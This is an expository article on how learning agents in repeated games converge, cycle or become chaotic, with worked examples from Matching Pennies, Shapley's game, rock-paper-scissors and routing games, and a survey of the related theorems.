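# Cycles and chaos when many learning agents adapt to one another

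## What does it mean for learning agents to converge, cycle or become chaotic?

Learning in games is the part of game theory that studies players who face one another repeatedly and adjust to what happens. Classical game theory identifies equilibria, which are combinations of strategies that no player has a reason to leave. For a long time, game theorists usually defended equilibria by arguing that players who could not reason their way to one would find it by trial and error. Sometimes players do, but in many games standard learning rules make them cycle through strategies or behave so irregularly that nobody can forecast their play in detail. Similar problems occur in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn from rewards at the same time. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi,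 2025) describes oscillations and abrupt shifts in performance as routine during training.

### A game and a learning rule

Matching Pennies is about the smallest game that shows the difficulty. Two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, Row wins 1 from Column. If they differ, Column wins 1 from Row. The payoffs always add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum game*. In the repeated version, the same two players play it round after round.

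In Matching Pennies, no pair of definite choices lasts. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting cycle. If Row expects Column to show heads, Row shows heads. Column's best reply is tails, so Row switches to tails, Column switches to heads, and the cycle repeats. The players can escape it by randomising. A *mixed strategy* is the set of probabilities with which a player chooses each available action, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Matching Pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time. Every strategy earns zero on average against an opponent who does this, so neither player gains by changing. If either player favours one side, even slightly, the other has a better reply than half and half.

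A *learning rule* turns past payoffs into the next strategy. The most studied one, *multiplicative weights*, gives every action a weight and multiplies it after each round by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. Write pₜ(a) for the probability of action a in round t, and vₜ(a) for what a would earn on average against the other players' current strategies. Then

pₜ₊₁(a) = pₜ(a) · exp(η·vₜ(a)) / Σ_b pₜ(b) · exp(η·vₜ(b)).

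The sum runs over all the player's actions and keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The *step size* η sets how strongly the learner reacts to the latest payoffs.

Multiplicative weights belongs to a larger family, *regularized learning*, also known as follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL or FoReL). A player in this family keeps a running total Y(a) of what each action would have earned so far, and picks the strategy p that maximises

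Σ_a p(a)·Y(a) − h(p)/η.

The penalty h keeps play spread out; without it, the player would always choose whichever action had the best record. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) works through two common penalties. The first, h(p) = Σ_a p(a)·log p(a), is lowest when all actions are equally likely, and it makes p(a) proportional to exp(η·Y(a)). Another round adds vₜ(a) to the total, which multiplies the weight by exp(η·vₜ(a)), as in the formula above. The other penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities, gives a learner that can drop an action entirely, which multiplicative weights never does. Theorists often replace separate rounds with continuous time. Multiplicative weights then becomes the *replicator dynamics*, an equation from evolutionary biology in which an action's probability grows at a percentage rate equal to its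 payoff minus the player's average payoff.

### One learner settles, two may not

Suppose Column shows heads 80% of the time and never changes. Row then gains 0.6 a round on average by playing heads and loses 0.6 by playing tails. With a step size of 0.5, multiplicative weights raises Row's odds of playing heads by a factor of about 1.8 every round. Starting from even, the odds pass 400 to 1 after ten rounds, and heads remains Row's best choice because Column never changes.

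When Column uses the same rule, Row's probability of heads rises from 50% to 65% and then to 77%. Column has no reason to change while Row is at 50%, but after that heads costs Column money, so Column's probability of heads starts to fall from 80%. After four updates, Row has reached 88% and Column has dropped to 47%. Column now plays tails more often than heads, so tails is the better choice for Row, just when Row's probability of heads is at its highest so far. Row's probability of heads then starts to fall, and the cycle continues in the other direction.

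A lone learner faces what Rudd-Jones and colleagues call a stationary environment, where the consequences of an action do not change over time. With several learners, each one's adaptation changes the problem that the others face, so even a player who calculates correctly can learn an answer that is already out of date.

### What no-regret guarantees cover

Researchers usually judge a learning rule by its *regret*: how much better a player would have done, on average, with the best single fixed action in hindsight. Over T rounds that is

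max over a of (1/T) · Σₜ [ payoff of a in round t − payoff actually earned in round t ].

A rule has *no regret* if this number shrinks to zero or below as T grows, whatever the opponents do. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that regularized learning in continuous time has regret of at most a constant divided by the elapsed time. When learning happens in separate rounds, the worst-case regret shrinks more slowly, like one over the square root of the number of rounds. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that multiplicative weights has no regret only if the players let their step size shrink towards zero.

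When every player has no regret, the frequencies of the combinations of actions played, taken over all rounds, approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of play under which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action, which is the no-regret condition stated for the whole group.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Row's average payoff is at least what Row's best fixed action would have earned against Column's average strategy, and the same goes for Column. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, both conditions can hold only if the average strategies are best replies to each other. In Matching Pennies, each player's average strategy therefore approaches heads half the time and tails half the time.

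All of this concerns averages and leaves open the *day-to-day play*, the strategies that the players use at each moment. Row can swing between 90% heads and 10% heads for ever and still average 50%. Some authors say that such play "converges weakly" to the equilibrium. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* objects that one might as well say that the moon converges weakly to the earth. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that a regret bound cannot distinguish between systems that converge, recur or are chaotic, because all three can have equally low regret.

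Outside zero-sum games, even the averages are less informative. The set of coarse correlated equilibria can be large, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of one that uses only actions that are always worse than some other action. The averages can also approach this set without ever settling on a single equilibrium.

### Telling the behaviours apart

The state of the system is a single point representing the strategies of all the players at one moment. Learning moves the point, and we want to know where it goes. We can imagine an observer who can watch the state, change it slightly, and rerun the whole system from a chosen starting point.

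At a *fixed point*, the learning rule leaves the agents' strategies unchanged. If the fixed point is stable, the strategies drift back to it after a small change. The agents' *moves* can still vary, since a strategy can assign probabilities to several moves. In matching pennies, for example, two players at the fixed point keep choosing heads or tails at random, each with probability one half.

A *limit cycle* is a closed loop of behaviour that nearby trajectories approach. The agents repeat the same sequence with a fixed period, and after a small disturbance they return to the same loop.

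*Poincaré recurrence* means that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. ("Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume.) A nudge reveals this behaviour, because nothing pulls play back to its earlier path. The standard example is Matching Pennies under the replicator dynamics. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes how play follows a closed loop around the equilibrium, where both players choose heads half the time, from any other starting point at which each player uses both heads and tails. A nudge moves the players to a neighbouring loop, where they stay.

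*Lyapunov chaos* is the exponential growth of tiny differences between starting points. A gap of size d grows roughly like d·exp(λt), where λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is positive. To test for it, an observer runs the system twice from almost identical starts and watches for the runs to separate. Making the starting gap ten times smaller keeps the runs close for only about 2.3/λ more units of time. Exponential separation alone does not establish chaos, because two trajectories can also separate exponentially as they go to infinity. Probabilities are bounded, so *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) treats a positive exponent on a closed and bounded space of strategies as sufficient for chaos. A system can be both recurrent and chaotic in this sense, so the observer has to test for both.

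A system has *Li-Yorke chaos* if it has uncountably many starting points such that the trajectories from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close and separating again, forever. Researchers prove this from the equations, because the definition concerns the whole infinite future and no finite record can establish it. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because an uncountable set can have zero volume, in which case a starting point picked at random would almost surely lie outside it.

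An observer often sees only the players' moves, such as heads or tails, and not the probabilities behind them. Pangallo and colleagues suggest distinguishing equilibrium from cycling by checking whether moves in different rounds are correlated. Players at a mixed equilibrium draw each move independently, so earlier moves don't help predict later ones, whereas the moves of cycling players have a correlation that fades slowly as the rounds get further apart.

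### From Shapley's game to computed cycles

The first rule that people expected to find equilibria was *fictitious play*, in which each player best-responds to the opponents' past frequencies. Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge in two-player zero-sum games, and some theorists conjectured that they always would. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* gave a counterexample in 1964, with three actions per player. Row earns 1 when the two choose the same number. Column earns 1 when Row and Column choose 1 and 3, or 3 and 2, or 2 and 1. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability, but fictitious play cycles through (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1) and back to (1,1), staying at each pair for longer than at the one before. In the limit, each stay is about 1.47 times as long as the last, so a full cycle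 takes nearly ten times as long as the previous one. The frequencies never converge because the latest stay is always long enough to shift them substantially. Together, the players earn more on the cycle, where one of them always earns 1, than at the equilibrium, where neither earns anything in a third of the rounds on average.

Jordan found a still smaller case in 1993, with three players and two actions each. The game is Matching Pennies on a ring, where each player wants to differ from the player before, and fictitious play again ends up on a six-step cycle. In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues studied a version in which a player earns 1 for heads against tails and a larger prize M for tails against heads. For large enough M, the replicator dynamics approaches the cycle from every fully mixed start except those where all three players have the same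 strategy. With M = 9, the three players together earn 10 a round on the cycle, compared with 2.7 at the equilibrium.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer later found chaos when they simulated two replicator learners playing rock-paper-scissors (*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, 2002). In their version, a tie gives one player a small amount ε and takes the same amount from the other, which keeps the game zero-sum. At ε = 0 the motion is regular and every Lyapunov exponent is zero. At ε = 0.25 some starting points give a positive exponent. The largest they list is about 0.049, which means that a small gap between two trajectories grows tenfold in about 47 units of time. Regular and chaotic starting points are finely mixed. In one series, where the first player initially plays rock half the time and splits the rest between paper and scissors, play is chaotic with 3% paper and regular with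 4%. Each player's average payoff still exactly equals the equilibrium payoff, though payoffs swing more along the way.

These examples left open which cycles a given game will produce, and Biggar and Papadimitriou now have a test for the stable ones. They draw a graph with a node for each combination of definite actions and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching. Under best-response dynamics, a continuous-time relative of fictitious play, payoffs build up at a constant rate between switches, so one lap of a cycle multiplies the accumulated payoffs by a fixed matrix. The cycle is stable if one eigenvalue of that matrix (a factor by which it stretches some direction) exceeds 1 and dominates the others, and if play starting in that direction follows the cycle. In Shapley's example this eigenvalue is about 10, the factor by which each lap is longer than the last. In Matching Pennies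 it is exactly 1, so the loops persist but don't attract other play.

Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that exactly the same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamics, and that a cycle of more than four steps with no arrow leading out of it is always stable. A computer can run the test in polynomial time, which in practice means quickly. But somebody has to propose a cycle to test first, and a repeating sequence can be far longer than the description of the game.

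## Why do standard learning rules cycle or turn chaotic even with two players?

The closed loops of Matching Pennies are one case of a general result. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has a fully mixed equilibrium, where both players use all their actions, then play under regularized learning in continuous time keeps returning close to its starting point. This property is called Poincaré recurrence.

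### Two conserved quantities

The proof tracks the running payoff total Y(a) for each of a player's actions instead of the player's strategy. Only the differences between a player's totals matter, because adding the same number to every total leaves the chosen strategy unchanged. In Matching Pennies, the state is therefore two numbers, Row's total for heads minus Row's total for tails, and the same difference for Column.

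As the points in a small region of starting points move through this space of differences, the region can stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same. This is because the opponent's strategy sets the rate at which an action's total grows, so a player's leads never directly affect how fast those leads grow. This part of the proof works in any game.

The second ingredient is a function that stays constant along every trajectory. Write pᵢ* for player i's equilibrium strategy. Then

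G = Σᵢ [ max over p of { Σ_a p(a)·Yᵢ(a) − hᵢ(p) } − Σ_a pᵢ*(a)·Yᵢ(a) ].

The maximum is the score, payoff minus penalty, of the strategy the learner picks. The last sum is what the equilibrium strategy would have earned so far. Each player's bracket changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus what pᵢ* would earn against the opponent's current strategy. When we add the two rates, the current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The other two terms cancel because the equilibrium is fully mixed, so Row's equilibrium strategy earns the same amount whatever Column does, and Column's equilibrium strategy loses that same amount whatever Row does.

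Because G is constant, the payoff differences stay within fixed bounds, and Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890 applies. If we look at the moving region at regular intervals, we see copies of equal volume, and a bounded space can't hold infinitely many of them without overlap. Because the motion is reversible, an overlap between any two copies means that the original region overlaps one of its later copies.

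The same brackets also give the regret bound. If we replace pᵢ* with any fixed strategy, player i's bracket falls over a time t by t times the average regret against that strategy. This fall cannot exceed the range of the penalty h, which is log 2, or about 0.69, for two actions and the entropy penalty. After 100 units of time, average regret is therefore at most 0.007, but the loop is still as wide as at the start.

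The result still holds if each player uses a different penalty. Rescaling a player's payoffs changes the trajectories, but they still recur. The result also holds for networks in which each player uses the same strategy in zero-sum games against all its neighbours, as long as the network has a fully mixed equilibrium. If a two-player game has no fully mixed equilibrium, G falls at first, and the players give up the actions that no equilibrium uses. Mertikopoulos and colleagues expect play to wander forever among the remaining actions unless the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses only one action in it. The rock-paper-scissors game in which Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos meets all the theorem's conditions.

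### Separate rounds push play outward

Let x and y be Row's and Column's probabilities of heads in Matching Pennies. With the entropy penalty, G equals −½·log[x(1−x)y(1−y)], so in continuous time the product x(1−x)y(1−y) stays constant. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium and approaches zero as either player becomes nearly certain to play one side.

In separate rounds, it is easiest to follow the log-odds a = log(x/(1−x)) and b = log(y/(1−y)). One round of multiplicative weights with step size η changes them to

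a + 2η(2y−1) and b − 2η(2x−1).

Starting from 60% heads for both players, with η = 0.5, the first rounds and the end of the first lap look like this:

| Round | x | y | x(1−x)y(1−y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.0576 |
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.551 | 0.0565 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.478 | 0.0552 |
| 15 | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.0194 |

After 15 rounds the players have gone once around the equilibrium, and both favour heads again, but much more strongly than before. In the plane of a and b, the curves of constant product are closed loops that bulge outward everywhere. Continuous learning follows one of these loops exactly. Players who update once per round instead take a straight step along the tangent, which always ends outside the loop, so they drift away from the equilibrium. A smaller step size slows the drift but does not remove it.

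### Expanding volume

Earlier proofs had shown that multiplicative weights with a constant step size moves away from any fully mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, asked what happens to a whole region of starting points. In Matching Pennies the answer takes one line of calculus. A small change in b shifts the next a by 4ηy(1−y) times as much, and a small change in a shifts the next b by −4ηx(1−x) times as much. Each round therefore multiplies the area of a small region by

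1 + 16η²x(1−x)y(1−y).

At x = y = 0.6 and η = 0.5 this factor is about 1.23, so the area grows by about 23%. Lengths must then grow by at least about 11% in some direction, so some neighbouring starting points move apart.

For other games the factor is 1 + Cη² plus smaller terms. In zero-sum games, C is the variance of Row's payoff after subtracting the separate effect of each player's action, when both actions are drawn from the players' current strategies. C is positive unless Row's payoff is always a number that depends only on Row's action minus a number that depends only on Column's. In that case, each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. Cheung and Piliouras conclude that multiplicative weights is Lyapunov chaotic in the space of cumulative payoffs, and that a tiny gap doubles within a time of order 1/η².

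But the factor shrinks towards 1 as play approaches the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. In the example it has already dropped to 1.08 by round 15, so the theorem covers only the rounds in which every probability stays above a chosen floor. If the whole region stayed above the floor indefinitely, its volume would grow exponentially. But no payoff total changes by more than η in a round, so the volume can grow no faster than a power of the number of rounds. Some points must therefore drop below the floor, and since this holds for every small region, such starting points exist everywhere in the interior.

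This is weaker than chaos in the everyday sense, because the exponential growth is temporary and an orderly outward spiral also produces it. Near the centre of Matching Pennies with η = 0.5, each round turns the state by about 27 degrees and increases its distance from the equilibrium by 12%, so nearby states separate exponentially even though the motion is simple. The growth can also be very slow. For games with two actions per player, the general theorem requires a step size of at most 1/512. (The example's η = 0.5 is far above that limit, but the area formula for Matching Pennies is exact.) At 1/512, the area takes about 180,000 rounds to double even at the centre, where it grows fastest, and play completes about 57 laps in that time. The volume results show that play is unstable and that forecasts get worse, but they do not establish the positive long-run exponent that Sato and colleagues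 measured.

After escaping the interior, both players can end up putting nearly all their probability on a single action. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, proved that in almost every zero-sum game, with a small enough step size, this eventually happens from some starting points arbitrarily close to any fully mixed equilibrium. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.005. In a window of 30,000 rounds, after nearly two million rounds of play, they counted 22 spells in which each player chose one action at least 99.5% of the time. Each spell lasted about 350 rounds, so together they filled roughly a quarter of the window, although the only equilibrium gives each action probability one third. The theorem does not establish how common the starting points that lead to such extremes are, since a set can come arbitrarily close to every point and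 still have zero volume.

No-regret guarantees require the step size to shrink over time, but the escape still occurs when it falls like one over the square root of the number of rounds, if the steps start out large enough. The results also extend to other regularized learners that never drop an action entirely.

### Optimistic updates and other games

A small change to the rule reverses the drift in zero-sum games. *Optimistic* multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoff vₜ(a) with 2vₜ(a) − vₜ₋₁(a), which assumes the payoff will change next round by as much as it did in the last one. Row can then start to lower its probability of heads while heads is still the better choice, if the payoff from heads is falling fast enough. Earlier work had proved that this rule converges in zero-sum games. Cheung and Piliouras show that it shrinks regions of starting points, multiplying their volume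 by about 1 − Cη², where the ordinary rule multiplies it by 1 + Cη².

In *coordination games*, where both players always receive the same payoff, C is negative and the two rules swap roles, so the ordinary rule contracts volume and the optimistic one expands it. Cheung and Piliouras present this as a "no free lunch" result, but expansion need not mean that players behave erratically. They point out that a region can grow in payoff space while each player's strategy converges to a single action, which is a good outcome in a coordination game if the two actions match.

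A learning rule can be unstable even when it shrinks areas in the space of strategies. Suppose two players each earn 1 for showing the same side of a coin and nothing otherwise. Let a and b be the amounts by which their probabilities of showing heads exceed one half. When a and b are small, one round of ordinary multiplicative weights with learning rate η multiplies a + b by about 1 + η/2 and a − b by about 1 − η/2. The product of these factors is below 1, so areas shrink, but a + b grows, so almost any small disturbance sends both players towards heads or both towards tails.

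Most games mix zero-sum and coordination incentives. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, split any two-player game into a zero-sum part and a coordination part and prove that the game's value of C is the sum of its parts' values. If the zero-sum part outweighs the coordination part at every combination of strategies, ordinary multiplicative weights expands volume as it does in a purely zero-sum game. The games where this happens have positive volume in the space of all two-player games, so a small change in the payoffs need not destroy the effect. Their definition of chaos, too, counts divergence only while trajectories stay inside a given region.

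### Persistent noise

So far every player has seen exact payoffs. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds random shocks that never fade, in games where players choose numbers rather than actions from a list. In two of its examples, each of two players adjusts their own number, x₁ or x₂, in the direction that raises their own payoff, and the only equilibrium is x₁ = x₂ = 0.

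In the first game, player 1 earns −x₁x₂ and player 2 earns x₁x₂. Without noise, play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. With noise of strength σ, the average squared distance grows without limit, by 2σ² per unit of time. Random fluctuations sometimes bring the players closer to equilibrium than they started, but the expected wait for this is infinite. In the long run, play spreads out so thinly that it has no stable distribution.

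In the second game, player 1 earns (x₂² − x₁²)/2 and player 2 again earns the negative of that. Each player now does best by moving towards zero, whatever the other does. Noise still prevents convergence, but play hovers around the equilibrium at an average squared distance of σ². Players who start 10σ away need on average at most 16 units of time to come within 2σ of the equilibrium.

Both games are zero-sum, so that property alone does not cause the drift. Only the second game has a pull back towards equilibrium, which comes from each player's own payoff. Lotidis and colleagues prove versions of both results for broader classes of games. The class without a pull includes the zero-sum games with finitely many actions discussed above, where noise drives play away from a fully mixed equilibrium and towards the boundary. In their results, a similar difference between the classes appears when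 learning happens in separate rounds with a constant step size. Constant steps are common in practice because shrinking steps make learning very slow.

### Does any rule always converge?

Optimistic updates restore convergence in zero-sum games, but they don't point to a rule that works in every game. According to Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's summary in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no *uncoupled* rule converges to Nash equilibrium in all games from every start. A rule is uncoupled if a player's updates depend on the other players' strategies only through the player's own payoffs. However, Hart and Mas-Colell also found a randomised uncoupled rule that almost certainly reaches approximate equilibria.

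Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) drop the restriction to uncoupled rules in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. They allow any rule that maps the players' current strategies to their next ones continuously, without randomness or memory, even if it uses full knowledge of the game. For convergence, they require the rule's *chain recurrent* points, those to which play can return if given arbitrarily small nudges along the way, to be exactly the Nash equilibria. They prove that for some games no such rule exists.

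One example is a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. That space has no holes, so the loop can shrink continuously to a point without leaving the space. If a learning rule drew all play onto the loop in the required sense, running it for long enough would carry every stage of this shrinking into a thin ring around the original loop. But a loop that winds around a ring cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. Play from some starting points must therefore never reach the equilibria.

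Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, explain how much this argument depends on its assumptions. The game is *degenerate*, meaning that coincidences among its payoffs give the players more best replies than usual. Almost all games have no such coincidences. The argument also uses a very demanding notion of convergence, which treats a connected set of equilibria as a single unit that must attract play uniformly. If play from every starting point only has to end at some equilibrium, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight toward it succeeds in every game. Milionis and colleagues had already described a rule of this kind for non-degenerate games, so the 2026 paper narrows the theorem's scope but doesn't find a mistake in it.

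Milionis and colleagues also give a version of their result for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching. It covers a set of games with positive volume, so the result no longer depends on degenerate games. But it requires a learning rule's chain recurrent points to be exactly the approximate equilibria. A rule that always converges directly to one exact equilibrium doesn't meet this requirement.

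Players can't head straight for an equilibrium without first finding it. Biggar and colleagues prove that if players could compute each step of such a rule efficiently, a computer could find Nash equilibria efficiently. A single step reveals a line that contains the equilibrium, and searching a line for equilibria takes only polynomial time. P would then equal PPAD, the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. They also construct a second family of convergent rules, which divides the space among several equilibria, and show that its steps are hard to compute as well.

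Their *Impossibility Conjecture* extends this to all rules with efficiently computable steps. Under the conjecture, if any such rule converged to Nash equilibrium in every game, P would equal PPAD. The known difficulty of computing equilibria does not prove the conjecture, because a rule could have easy steps and still need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues do not prove it either, and they give a reason to expect that a proof will be difficult. The usual strategy would be to query the supposed rule at a modest number of points and work out an equilibrium from the answers. They show that, unless P equals PPAD, an adversary can answer every query using a standard rule that anyone could compute, then produce a convergent rule that fits all the answers.

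## Does adding more agents make convergence less likely?

Impossibility results concern the worst-case game for a learning rule. They don't establish how often agents fail to converge in ordinary games, or whether failure becomes more common as agents are added. One way to find out is to generate payoffs at random, let the agents learn, and count how often they converge.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, did this for two players with 50 actions each. Their players used a simple form of *experience-weighted attraction*, a rule that experimental economists use to model how people learn. Each player keeps a score Q(a) for every action, updates it each round to

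(1 − α)·Q(a) + v(a),

and plays a with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(a)). As before, v(a) is the action's expected payoff. The *memory loss rate* α sets how quickly old payoffs fade. At α = 0.01, a payoff loses half its weight in 69 rounds. The *intensity of choice* β does the job of the step size, and with α = 0 the rule is multiplicative weights.

Play settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, it usually ended in limit cycles or chaos. Galla and Farmer confirmed the chaos by computing Lyapunov exponents. Some of it had so many independent directions of motion that it was practically indistinguishable from noise. In one example, an action's probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between periods of frequent use. Experiments with people suggest a ratio α/β of about 0.03, which could put human players in the chaotic range,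 but those experiments used games with few actions.

### Random games with more players

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extend the study to p players with m actions each. For every combination of actions, they draw each player's payoff from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and keep the payoffs fixed while the players learn. Any two players' payoffs from the same combination have correlation Γ/(p − 1). The competition parameter Γ is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 when payoffs are unrelated, and p − 1 when all players receive the same payoff. They analyze learning in continuous time, where only the ratio α/β matters and the volume expansion caused by separate rounds does not occur.

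Forgetting pulls each player back towards choosing all actions equally often. When α/β is large, this pull dominates, and play reaches the same fixed point whatever the starting strategies. This fixed point is usually not exactly a Nash equilibrium, because the pull never stops. When α/β is small and Γ is positive, there are many fixed points, and the starting strategies determine which one the players reach. If Γ is negative instead, play is mostly chaotic, with limit cycles common near the boundary of the stable region. In three-player examples with 20 actions, β = 0.05 and Γ = −0.5, play reached a fixed point when α was 0.1, followed a limit cycle when it was 0.038 and was chaotic when it was 0.037.

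The boundary has a simple formula when Γ = 0 and the number of actions is very large. Let q measure how uneven the strategies are, with q = 1 when all actions are equally likely. An action's expected payoff is an average over the opponents' choices. If opponents concentrate on fewer actions, less averages out, and the variance of expected payoffs is proportional to q^(p−1), with one factor of q per opponent. Players then turn these payoffs into probabilities exponentially, so at a fixed point

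q = exp( (β/α)² · q^(p−1) ).

Uneven play makes payoffs more uneven, which makes play more uneven still. If we take logarithms and write w = (p − 1)·log q, the condition becomes w·exp(−w) = (p − 1)(β/α)². The left side can never exceed 1/e, so a fixed point of this kind exists only if

α/β ≥ √(e(p − 1)).

The threshold is about 1.6 for 2 players, 3.3 for 5 and 4.9 for 10. For negative Γ, Sanders and colleagues solved the equations numerically and found that the boundary depends less on Γ as the number of players increases. The area of the unstable region between Γ = −1 and Γ = 0 therefore grows without limit, roughly as √(e(p − 1)). In two-player zero-sum games any amount of forgetting is enough for stability, but with three or more players a minimum amount is needed.

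These comparisons depend on how β is measured. With more opponents, random payoffs average out over more combinations, so a player's actions differ less in expected payoff. Sanders and colleagues compensate by using a rescaled β, equal to the original divided by √(m^(p−1)). With ten actions, holding the rescaled β fixed makes players in a five-player game react about 32 times as strongly to a given payoff difference as players in a two-player game. Under the same formula, holding the original β fixed would lower the threshold for α/β from 0.52 with two players to 0.033 with five, so adding players would make play more stable. The result therefore applies to learners who react more strongly to a given payoff difference as the differences between their options shrink.

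Simulations can test only small cases, because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated games with 2, 3, 4 and 5 players, using 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively. For each combination of α and Γ, they ran the learning rule from 500 random starting points for up to 500,000 steps. The unstable region spread to larger α as the number of players rose. Theory and simulation agreed well for two players, but with five players and four actions, play often settled where the theory predicts instability. This is probably because the theory assumes a very large number of actions, since agreement in two-player games improved as the number of actions grew. If having fewer actions makes play more stable, the drop from 50 actions to 4 can't explain why instability spread.

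The evidence for chaos is weaker than the evidence for instability. The theory can predict where the fixed point becomes unstable but not what replaces it, and all simulation runs that neither settled nor repeated themselves were classified as chaotic. Sanders and colleagues report that Lyapunov exponents confirm chaos in most of the unstable region for negative Γ, but they don't tabulate the exponents and they mention numerical problems in computing them. Some runs also look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapse to a fixed point.

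In the chaotic runs, calm periods alternated with periods in which payoffs swung widely. This pattern, known as *clustered volatility*, also occurs in financial markets, and it was stronger in simulations with more than two players. Sanders and colleagues suspect it is linked to the way actions go in and out of use. In one three-player example, the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

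### Congestion games

Random games have no particular structure. In a *congestion game*, agents choose among routes or other resources whose payoff falls as more agents use them, and the number of agents matters for a different reason. These games have a reputation for stability because agents that learn slowly reliably converge in them.

Suppose N drivers choose between two identical routes every morning, and each driver adds one unit to the cost of the chosen route. If a share x takes the first route, the costs are Nx and N(1 − x). All drivers use multiplicative weights with step size ε. One round then changes L, the log-odds of taking the first route, to

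L − a(2x − 1), where a is about εN.

Close to the even split, 2x − 1 is about L/2, so each round multiplies L by 1 − a/2. If a is between 2 and 4, the drivers overshoot the even split by less each round and settle there, but if a is above 4, they overshoot by more. With ε = 0.001, 3,000 drivers therefore settle at the even split, while 5,000 do not.

For 5,000 drivers, a = 5. If 60% of them start on the first route, its share goes to 36%, 70%, 24%, 81% and 16%, and eventually alternates between about 14% and 86%. The total cost is then about 50% above that of an even split, which is optimal. Average loads still look balanced, because each route carries half the traffic over any two days. But a single driver who stuck to one route would have an average daily cost of 0.5N, while the learners average about 0.75N because most of them are on the crowded route each day. Their regret stays high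 because their step size never shrinks.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, a paper from Google DeepMind, generalise this to costs that grow like the load to the power d. The effective step size a is then about εNᵈ, and the even split is stable only if

a < 2^(d+1)/d.

Above the threshold, almost every starting point leads to a two-step cycle. As a grows, nearly all drivers switch from one route to the other at each step, and the cost approaches 2ᵈ times the optimum. That is twice the optimum for linear costs and 16 times for d = 4. When d = 4, doubling the traffic also multiplies a by 16. A small enough ε prevents the cycle, but drivers would need to know the total traffic and how steeply costs rise in order to choose it.

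The drivers' behavior can also become chaotic, which makes it harder to predict than a two-step cycle. In *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved that two routes with different linear costs lead to Li-Yorke chaos once a is large enough. They showed that there is a cycle that repeats every three rounds, which by a classical theorem implies cycles of every other length and Li-Yorke chaos. The average share on each route still exactly equals its equilibrium value. If ε shrinks over time, the drivers eventually settle, though possibly after a very long chaotic period, and a growing population can cancel the effect of the shrinking steps.

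Piliouras and colleagues give a similar example for gradient descent, so the chaos is not limited to multiplicative weights. Let x be the share using the first of two routes. The second route always has a cost of 2/3. The first has a cost of 2x/3 when x is at most 0.7, and about 5x − 3.03 above that. Each round, x falls by the first route's cost minus the second's. Starting at 0.1, x goes to 0.7, then 0.9, then back to 0.1.

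In these models, all drivers learn at the same speed from the same starting point. Bielawski and colleagues let both vary. They proved that slow learners still converge and that, if the routes have different costs and all drivers learn fast enough, the system is still Li-Yorke chaotic. In a simulation with 999 types of driver, the types' strategies kept jumping around, but the average costs of the two routes quickly became equal.

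### Chaos with very low regret

The drivers in these examples have high regret, so agents that meet a stricter standard might behave more regularly. One such standard is low *swap regret*. A player's swap regret is how much better it would have done, on average, by consistently replacing its actions according to the best set of swaps in hindsight, such as playing tails every time it played heads.

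Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six agents, each with two actions, in which low swap regret doesn't prevent chaos. Under the replicator dynamics, each agent's average swap regret falls in proportion to one over the elapsed time, the fastest rate known for such learning. The agents' average strategies over time converge to a Nash equilibrium, but their strategies at each moment change chaotically, with a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.049.

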